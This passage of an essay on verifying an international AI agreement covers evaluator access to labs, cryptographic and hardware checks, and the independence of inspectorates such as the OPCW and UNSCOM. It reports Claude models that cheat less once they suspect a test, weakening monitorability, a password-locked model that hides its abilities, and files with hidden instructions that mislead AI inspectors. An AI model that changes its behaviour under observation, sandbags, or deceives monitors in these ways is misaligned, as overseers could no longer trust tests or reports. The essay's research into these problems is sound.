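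Outsiders have already had extensive access to one leading company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic removed this evidence even though it had invited METR in. A government reading a similar report about its rival would want to know a lot more.

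Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Using several organisations would be better than using one, because readers could see whether the evaluators agreed.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing the finished model is the most direct way to learn what it can do. Inspectors could send it questions as a customer would, which would reveal few of the developer's secrets, but they could not be sure that they were testing the real model. To check, they would need to compare its weights with those in use, on a computer that kept both secret. Tests are also better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because the developer or the model may have deliberately lowered the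 score. According to MIRI, AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may realise it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

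A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so an inspector would need to see whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. If a rule allowed cheating in at most 10% of tests, Fable 5.2 would pass with that sentence and fail without it. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because peralice chose the sentence that had been the most revealing in earlier experiments. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

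Anthropic also looked for this in Mythos 5.2, by examining the model's internal workings during automated tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An inspector would need to know both before relying on a test that found no problems.

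Inspectors could avoid the problem by studying records of real use, but this would expose customers' conversations. Those records may also be getting less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. This matters for the incident channel too, because after an AI system breaks into a foreign network, investigators will want to reconstruct what it was trying to do.

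### Six layers of evidence

No single kind of evidence is good enough alone. Baker and colleagues propose combining six "layers", each of which could in principle address all four ways of cheating.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own signed records of what they ran | Flawed chips, or manufacturers that one side distrusts |
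| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Physical measurements, combined with re-running | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hostile, and hard for outsiders to check |

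The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. Records made by the chips could be the most precise, but a hidden flaw in the chips would undermine them. Taps and sensors can come from other suppliers, so they could still catch a discrepancy, and some versions fit onto existing chips. A government would need engineers to defeat all this equipment, and each of them could become a whistleblower or a foreign spy's source. The last three layers need no new technology, so they could start while engineers developed the first three.

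Extra layers of verification help only if they cover the method a cheating government would use. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching secret work at a declared site, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But if only intelligence agencies could find an undeclared site, and they had a 30% chance of doing so, a government that wanted to cheat would build one.

A neutral inspectorate would have no spies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar tips, which would come mainly from the two governments it was supposed to be independent of.

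### What inspectors could check today

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, rates how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
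| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a government that shares knowledge or chips has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them.

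Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. The second assumption looks realistic after Kaplan's disclosure.

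The "yes" for data centres depends on governments installing special verification hardware in them and building a data centre that both sides have checked. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid are a start, but a serious five-year effort would cost far more and have to involve the governments.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Both teams agree that much of the technology is not ready. They differ mainly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, while Harack and colleagues assume that governments have secrets they will insist on protecting. Harack and colleagues' assumption is closer to how Washington and Beijing behave now.

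By these ratings, inspectors in 2025 could not have checked either a compute threshold or compulsory testing before release, but they might be able to check both around 2030 if work on the equipment begins well before the two governments agree on a limit. The pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is closest to the agreement on weapons, which inspectors could check only to a limited extent even after that work.

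## Can cryptography or sealed hardware replace a trusted party?

Re-running part of a training job is the best check on what the job did, but it requires records that neither the United States nor China would show the other. An outsider whom both trusted completely, which cryptographers call a trusted third party, would solve the problem. It would collect everyone's secrets, compute the agreed answer, announce it and forget the rest. Nobody is that reliable, so cryptographers have spent four decades designing procedures that produce the same answer without anyone seeing all the secrets.

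### Comparing answers in private

In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers call the solutions secure multi-party computation. To see how they work in a simpler case, suppose Washington and Beijing want to know whether both would accept a particular compute threshold, but neither wants to reveal that it would accept if the other would not.

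1. Washington makes up four random keys, one for each answer it could give and one for each answer Beijing could give.
2. It writes out the four possible outcomes: "yes" if both accept, and "no" for the other three combinations. It locks each outcome with the two keys for that combination, then shuffles them.
3. It sends Beijing the locked outcomes and the key for its own real answer. The key is just a random number, so Beijing can't tell which answer it stands for.
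4. Beijing collects the key for its own answer through a procedure that lets it take only one key and hides its choice from Washington.
5. Beijing's two keys open exactly one outcome. It reads the outcome and tells Washington.

A government that answers "no" learns nothing about the other's answer, because the result would be "no" either way. The same method could do part of a discreet mediator's job by showing whether two positions overlap. It can't stop either side from lying about what it would accept. It is also slow, because harder questions need long chains of these locked tables, and one run of even a small AI model would need billions.

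### Who gets the answer first

In step 5, Beijing learns the result before Washington does and could keep it to itself. Better mathematics can't fully remove this problem. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that without a third party, two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange, in which either both get what they want or neither does.

Roughly, the argument is that when two governments exchange secrets by sending messages in turn, one must be able to work out the other's secret first, and it can then stop sending. At the start neither can work out the other's secret, and at the end both can. Each message reaches only one side, so no single message can bring both sides to that point at once.

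Two parties can get close to a fair exchange by splitting their secrets into small pieces and taking turns releasing them, so that whoever quits is only slightly ahead. They can also use a third party that steps in only if one side complains. If neither side complained, it could cover a thousand exchanges without handling any of them, which is much less work than holding the assets throughout, as Algeria's central bank did in 1981. In arms control, the risk of one side quitting partway is also less serious than it sounds, because the other government would see it happen.

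### Proving a fact without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a red ball and a green ball look identical to a colour-blind inspector, and the balls' owner wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which is which. The inspector hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The owner can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but would otherwise have to guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

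To prove facts about a data file, its owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that hides the file's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes the file. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that would let two countries track each other's warheads this way. It combines fingerprinting methods so that neither country has to rely on the other's alone. The prototype has so far run only in simulation.

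Proofs about AI models are possible but take a lot of computation. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, while the pass itself takes well under a second. Spot checks would make this practical. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the example's 200,000-chip fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, an inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all requests broke the rules.

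The estimate covers a fairly small model answering users. Producing a proof for a large training run would be much harder. Harack and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs potentially ideal but impractical at scale for now. Like a re-run, a proof would miss any job the developer left out of its records.

### Who builds the box?

Nuclear inspectors faced a physical version of this problem. A radiation measurement can show whether a container holds a real warhead, but it also reveals how the warhead is built. Inspectors therefore wanted an information barrier, in this case a closed box that showed only a red or green light.

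From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to let the IAEA confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not being reused in new ones. Their system would check whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass, without displaying the measurements. They developed prototypes and a draft agreement, but the governments never put them into practice.

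Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Britain could not legally share weapon designs with Norway, so the barrier had to work. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played a country with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors. They used a jointly designed box, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The exercise was a useful test of procedure, but the two countries were allies and neither had a strong reason to cheat.

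Both projects faced the question of who builds the box. If the host builds it, the inspector may suspect that the green light comes on no matter what is inside. If the inspector builds it, the host may suspect that it secretly stores the measurement. The usual remedy is to make several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart at home. But the box that measured the warhead can't leave the site, because it might contain secrets, so the inspector never gets to examine it.

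American laboratories tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to check. One system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on basic hardware that inspectors could examine completely. Cankaya concludes that over three decades of this work, researchers failed to build jointly trusted electronics for anything but the simplest tasks.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test that needed no electronics to keep the secret. The inspector compares the contents of a container with a warhead already known to be real. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through the real warhead leaves 300 bubbles in a detector. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles into the detector beforehand, so the inspector counts 1,000 and never learns the 300. A fake that produced only 250 bubbles would bring the total to 950.

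The host might try to cheat by preparing a detector with 750 bubbles for the fake. So the host has to prepare both detectors in advance, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which one goes behind which object. If they end up the wrong way round, the totals are 1,050 and 950, and the inspector knows that something is wrong. A cheat escapes half the time in one test and about once in 1,000 times in ten tests. (Real counts vary by chance, so inspectors would allow a margin.)

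*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses film. The host exposes the film in advance to a negative image of the object, so that an honest test leaves it plain grey. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with bubble detectors on blocks of steel and aluminium. The experiment worked, but an inspector would still need a warhead known to be real for comparison, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on duty and watched ever since. The nearest equivalent in AI is to check that a model in use is identical to one that inspectors have already approved, which is much easier than judging a new model.

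### Chips that sign for their own work

Attestation is the most mature of the AI methods. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts up, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it.
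3. An outsider sends a new random number. The machine returns it with the fingerprints, all signed, so the outsider knows that the report is not an old one.
4. The outsider compares the fingerprints with those of software it has checked, and sends its secret data only if they match.

The same hardware encrypts its memory, so even the owner of the building can't read the data. Recent Nvidia chips support this technique, called confidential computing, and lose less than 5% of their speed. Two organisations can use such a machine as a trusted third party. Both check the software and then send in their secrets, and the machine releases only the output they agreed on.

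Confidential computing's guarantee fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. A hospital renting computers can reasonably assume they won't, but Beijing could not, because the main suppliers are American companies subject to American law. People with physical access have also repeatedly defeated existing sealed hardware. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes confidential computing as probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that a great power is determined to steal.

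Developers and evaluators have begun to use sealed hardware. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to risk the developer seeing its test questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried running a test inside a sealed machine. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the whole process took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

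The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety questions that no model had seen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw Google's weights and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

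The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. The test ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. The model also fit on a single chip, while the largest models need many. Google had good reasons to want an honest test, but a government whose model might break a treaty would not have such reasons.

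Whoever rents the sealed machine can also switch it off. Attestation therefore protects the secrets but can't guarantee that everyone gets the answer.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would inspect and guard together, preferably in a country aligned with neither. A developer's own machines would produce fingerprints of their code and data while running, and the other government would keep the fingerprints. The developer would later send the encrypted code and data to the centre. Computers there would confirm that they matched the fingerprints, run the other government's secret tests on them, release the results and delete everything. The developer could not substitute innocent code or data afterwards, because the fingerprints would not match.

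Secret tests can themselves reveal military secrets. For example, a test might measure whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and a rival would learn from the result how to hide its tanks. So somebody has to check the tests, and the people who do this need checking too. Harack and colleagues suggest that experts from neutral countries might be allowed to see more of both sides' code than either rival could.

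A human assessor could also step in when the automatic tests give an unclear result. The assessor would look at the material inside the centre and send out only a yes or a no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Unlike a computer whose memory can be wiped, the assessor would remember the material, and so might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for years afterwards. In the extreme case, the assessor would live and work in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

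Another of their ideas is to lock each newly trained model with two keys, one from each government, so that the developer could not use a dangerous model before it had been tested. But this recreates the fair exchange problem, because the testing government could withhold its key and keep its rival's model locked. Harack and colleagues see some value in the power to withhold a key, since a delay would press the developer to resolve doubts. I expect the developer's government would see it as blackmail. A neutral body with a copy of the testing government's key could release it once the model passed its tests.

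Nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but the main security problems have no publicly known solution. For example, cutting the building off from outside networks would protect the secrets but make it harder for the two governments to monitor it remotely.

### Three computers in a sealed room

In Cankaya's design, each government would rely on its own computers, so the two would not need chips they both trust. The parts they shared would be simple enough to examine under a microscope. The most important is a glass splitter, which copies the light in one optical fibre into several and has no electronics that could hide a backdoor.

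The inspecting government would attach a network tap to a group of AI chips. The tap would turn all the traffic into fingerprints and send only those home. A splitter would give the host a copy of the outgoing signal, so it could recalculate the fingerprints and check that nothing else was leaving. The host would keep the original data.

The inspecting government would then pick fingerprints at random, and the host would have to put the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room would hold at least three computers from different suppliers: one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting government and one by a third party. Each would repeat the computation and check it against the rules. An answer would leave the room only if they all agreed, and any disagreement would start an investigation.

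So even a design for rivals who trust nobody includes a third party. The third party's computer makes cheating harder because an attacker would have to fool it too. The third party would have to obtain or build a computer that neither rival could have tampered with, which few countries can do.

A hostile computer could leak a secret one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose, so Cankaya would cap the number of disagreements allowed before the computer's owner comes under suspicion. Only a random sample of the work needs checking. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the inspecting government can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work broke the rules, however large the data centre is. But 0.1% of a million chips is a thousand chips, which could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year at full speed. By Kaplan's account of this year's Claude models, that could be enough to matter.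 Lowering the 0.1% figure to 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks.

The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system, though many of the parts exist. Stock exchanges already copy and record their network traffic in a similar way. One reader objected that repeating a computation exactly would require developers to freeze much of their software, and later withdrew the objection for serving users but not for training. Another reader pointed out that the system does not cover data centres the inspecting government doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and considers this mostly a political problem.

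### An AI model as the inspector

Some rules depend on what a computation means. Enforcing a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, for example, requires someone to read and understand the model's answers. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, too many for people to review, and suggests using AI models instead. An AI inspector could read a secret document, give a verdict and then lose all memory of the document.

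Researchers have built small prototypes of AI verifiers. Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude judge, from readings of chips' power use, memory and temperature, whether the chips were training a model or serving users. In another system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Neither system has been tested against a government trying to deceive it.

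Limiting the possible answers reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. If each answer is one of four options, it can carry two bits of information, so 10,000 questions could reveal up to 2,500 bytes, about a page of text. That is far too little to leak a model's weights but might be enough to describe a valuable training method. The two governments would therefore also have to limit the number of questions.

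It's also unclear whose model should be the inspector, since the strongest ones are American and Chinese. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing can't separate tests based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. Washington would presumably object to a Chinese model for the same reason. Each government could supply one inspector, and they could compare the verdicts. But a developer might hide instructions in its files that misled both models, and if only one was misled, somebody would have to decide which verdict to accept.

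### What people would still have to decide

Dong argues that rivals should build technical checks without waiting for political trust. This seems right, and it is encouraging that a Chinese scholar is making the argument. The checks would greatly reduce how much an outsider needed to see, but people would still have to build the system, choose its rules and judge its odd results.

Building it requires trust in the people who install and guard the equipment. Cankaya proposes that inspectors of different backgrounds watch each other, and that either side be allowed to take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory. The warhead box raised the same problem on a smaller scale, but both sides can examine a piece of glass, which they could not do with the electronics in the box.

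Software can enforce only the rules people write. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs badly unless the user types a secret password. It would pass a test of its abilities without revealing them, and the proof that it had passed would still be valid. Dong expects the two sides to keep disagreeing about where to draw the red lines and where the test data should come from.

Odd results may be the hardest problem. A fingerprint that doesn't match could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. If an AI inspector checks 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. If the host uses half a percent of its capacity for forbidden work, and the inspector catches every case it checks, the daily total of flags rises to about 150. The host could say that the inspector had become less accurate.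 At a site with a million chips, half a percent of capacity could do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed.

Better software would reduce the false alarms, and the two governments could agree in advance on how many to expect. But to settle a disputed case, someone would have to look at the job itself and would then see the secrets the system is meant to hide.

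## How do neutral bodies lose their neutrality?

Anyone who settled a disputed AI case would see secrets that one government had refused to show the other, so both governments would want to know who could put pressure on that person. Treaties usually address this with a rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government. But such rules are easy to write, and asking what a hostile government could do to the body is more useful. Governments have withheld money, dismissed staff, planted spies, shut inspectors out and cut off services. The table turns these actions into five tests of independence.

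| Test | Question to ask | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Could the body pay its staff if one rival stopped contributing? | OPCW, 2002 | Survived, but lost its head |
| Staff | Could one rival dismiss its people, block their appointment or tempt them away? | OPCW, 2002; WTO appeal judges, 2019 | The OPCW survived; the appeal judges stopped work |
| Information | Could one rival spy through it, or decide what it knows? | UN inspectors in Iraq, 1999 | Fatal |
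| Jurisdiction | Could a government shut it out of the places it has to see? | Neutral inspectors in Korea, 1956; IAEA in Iran since 2025 | Fatal in Korea; the IAEA survives but can't do its job in Iran |
| Supply | Could it carry on without one rival's equipment? | International Criminal Court, 2025 | Survived |

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW in 1997. Three years later its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

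In March the United States asked the OPCW's council to call for his resignation. The vote was 17 in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, short of the 28 votes needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions had protected him in the council, which needs two thirds of all its members to act, but they did not count in the special session, which needed only two thirds of those voting yes or no.

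Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. He said the United States had threatened to withhold its dues, about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, if he stayed. The judges did not rule on the alleged threat, but they wrote in *Judgment No. 2232* that the OPCW's members "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States.

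The OPCW argued that Bustani's dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review, and that a loss of confidence was reason enough for it. The judges rejected both arguments. They said that fixed terms protect the heads of international organisations from political pressure, and that they could not do so if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, they said, but only after a hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had. In July 2003 they awarded him his pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new head.

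The ruling helps other international officials, but a few years of one person's salary is a small sum for a great power. The OPCW survived, oversaw the destruction of the declared stockpiles, and angered Russia by blaming the Syrian government for chemical attacks. It has never had to make a comparable finding against the United States, so its record can't show whether Bustani's successors became more careful with Washington. An AI agreement could protect its chief inspector better by forbidding any vote on dismissal until an independent panel has found misconduct.

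A government can also disable a body by refusing to replace people who leave. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had seven judges, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and it took three to hear a case. A country that loses a dispute can still appeal, but the body can't hear the appeal. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal avoids deadlock over appointments by letting an outside official fill disputed seats.

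### Who pays for the checking

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost more than a fifth of its funding in 2011, when the United States stopped paying because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. It cut its programmes but survived. An AI inspectorate that Washington and Beijing funded equally would lose half its income if either stopped paying, and this would be most likely to happen just after an unwelcome finding.

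The two governments could pay for several years in advance or set up an endowment. A $2 billion fund earning 5% would bring in $100 million a year, roughly what the OPCW spends. The fund would have to be held where neither government could freeze it. President Carter's 1979 order freezing Iranian assets reached deposits in the overseas branches of American banks, so keeping the money in London would not be enough if the bank were American.

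Private evaluators of AI models already face a version of this problem. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. That December, OpenAI announced a record score on it. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch had agreed not to reveal the funding sooner. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that promise. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and began setting aside some problems that OpenAI had not seen.

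An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs the company's permission to study its work. METR could study Anthropic's research this autumn only by invitation, and an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful. A treaty or law that guaranteed access would remove that reason, which is probably the biggest advantage an official inspectorate would have over existing evaluators.

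### The inspector's next job

The pay gap that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe between inspectors and senior AI engineers makes it hard to keep inspectors independent, as well as to hire them. An inspector on $130,000 who could earn $1 million at one of the companies under inspection would gain $870,000 a year by moving there. The company wouldn't have to offer a bribe, because the inspector would already know who was hiring and what sort of person they liked to hire.

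A seven-year limit on service like the OPCW's would make this worse for AI, since every inspector would have to look for another job. Permanent contracts would reduce the temptation, but an inspector who had been away from AI development for ten years might not recognise the latest ways of cheating.

Another option is to bar former inspectors from working at AI companies for a set period and pay them during it. With 100 inspectors on seven-year terms, about 14 would leave each year. If each received $500,000 a year for two years, the scheme would cost about $14 million a year. Two governments could afford that, though it would be a large item in a budget the size of the OPCW's. The scheme also wouldn't stop a home government from influencing its inspectors by promoting them, refusing them a security clearance or making life difficult for their families. The inspectorate would therefore want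 a good share of its staff to come from countries other than the two rivals.

### Antennas in the monitoring equipment

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraqi security units moved evidence around to keep it away from the inspectors, so UNSCOM accepted help from governments, including equipment to eavesdrop on those units. It also borrowed much of its staff from governments.

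Gellman reported in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (January 1999) that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed he had convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine Saddam Hussein's government. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999) in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. This defence has some merit, because the same Iraqi organisation hid the weapons and guarded Saddam, so anyone eavesdropping on it to find the weapons would also learn about his security.

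A second operation was much harder to excuse. That March, Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that American agencies had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they ran for the inspectors, and used them to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this surveillance had nothing to do with UNSCOM's job of finding banned weapons. The White House insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

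UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq just before the December air strikes, and Iraq never let them back. The spying scandal was not the only cause, since Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years before anyone reported the spying. But the scandal confirmed one of Iraq's main accusations and made UNSCOM very hard to defend in the Security Council.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees and whose budget came from Iraqi oil sales. Its head, Hans Blix, held that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get nothing in return. UNMOVIC went into Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and there turned out to be none. The United States and Britain still invaded in March 2003. The reforms had made the inspectors more independent, but the US government still did not believe their findings.

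UNMOVIC's rules would be a good start for an AI inspectorate, but they cover only what people do deliberately. Network taps and power sensors would sit beside some of the most valuable secrets in either country, and a hidden transmitter could send those secrets out without any inspector knowing, as happened in Iraq. Cankaya's proposal for laboratory checks on randomly chosen parts would help with this.

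### Why inspectors still need tips

Inspectors may still need intelligence after UNSCOM, even if refusing it altogether seems safer. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, though risky for both the agencies and the inspectors. Inspectors would have struggled to find Iran's hidden enrichment work and Syria's suspected reactor by themselves.

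Carnegie and Carson (2019) explain in *The Disclosure Dilemma* why governments often keep quiet about violations they have discovered. Publishing the evidence can reveal how they got it. A photograph shows how good a satellite's camera is, and a transcript shows whose phone they tapped. An international body can help if it receives the tip in confidence, sends its own inspectors and publishes only what they find.

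To test this, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more intelligence and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA was also gaining wider inspection powers and environmental sampling in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to better protection of secrets. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a good argument for giving an AI inspectorate a secure way to receive tips.

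Carnegie and Carson recognise that tips also give some influence to the governments that supply them. Suppose the United States and China each hide ten data centres. American agencies find and report six of China's, while Chinese agencies find and report two of America's. Inspectors who treated every tip the same way would catch China three times as often, although both countries had cheated equally. China would call this bias, and the inspectors could not answer the accusation without describing the tips.

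A government could also send in a false tip to get inspectors into a building it was curious about. An inspectorate could limit both problems by choosing a fixed share of its visits at random or from its own analysis, and by never accusing anyone based on a tip alone. Even then, it would catch more violations by the country with weaker secrecy.

### Neutral nations in Korea

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, except as replacements. It set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its forces had not fought in the war, so all four qualified. But Poland and Czechoslovakia were communist allies of the Soviet Union and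 had an obvious stake in which side gained.

The commission had 20 inspection teams, ten at ports in the North and South and ten that could travel. It had two members from each camp, so neither camp could outvote the other. The Americans came to believe the North was rearming out of sight while inspectors closely watched the South's ports. Many South Koreans wanted the inspectors out. In August 1955 about 1,200 railway workers and 300 veterans tried to storm the inspectors' compound at Incheon, and American troops drove them back with tear gas.

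In May 1956 the UN Command told the port inspection teams to leave the South. They left in June, and the teams in the North left within days, less than three years after inspections began. A year later the United States announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and by January 1958 it had nuclear-capable rockets and artillery in South Korea.

The commission still exists, but it carries out no inspections in the North. North Korea forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995 because their countries had turned to the West after communism fell. Five Swedish and five Swiss officers remain near the border, and North Korea ignores their reports.

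The Iran-US Claims Tribunal also began with members whom each side had picked, but it is still working after 45 years. One difference is that its six appointees choose three more, which makes a majority possible. Another is that the tribunal sits in The Hague, where neither government can expel it. Inspectors can't avoid expulsion so easily, because they have to work where the evidence is.

### Iran and the IAEA

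The largest current dispute over access began on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA stopped its field work. In early July Iran put into effect a law requiring Tehran's approval for any inspection, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). The remaining inspectors left on 4 July, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on* (2025). Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* says that Iran expelled them, but the IAEA says it withdrew them for their safety.

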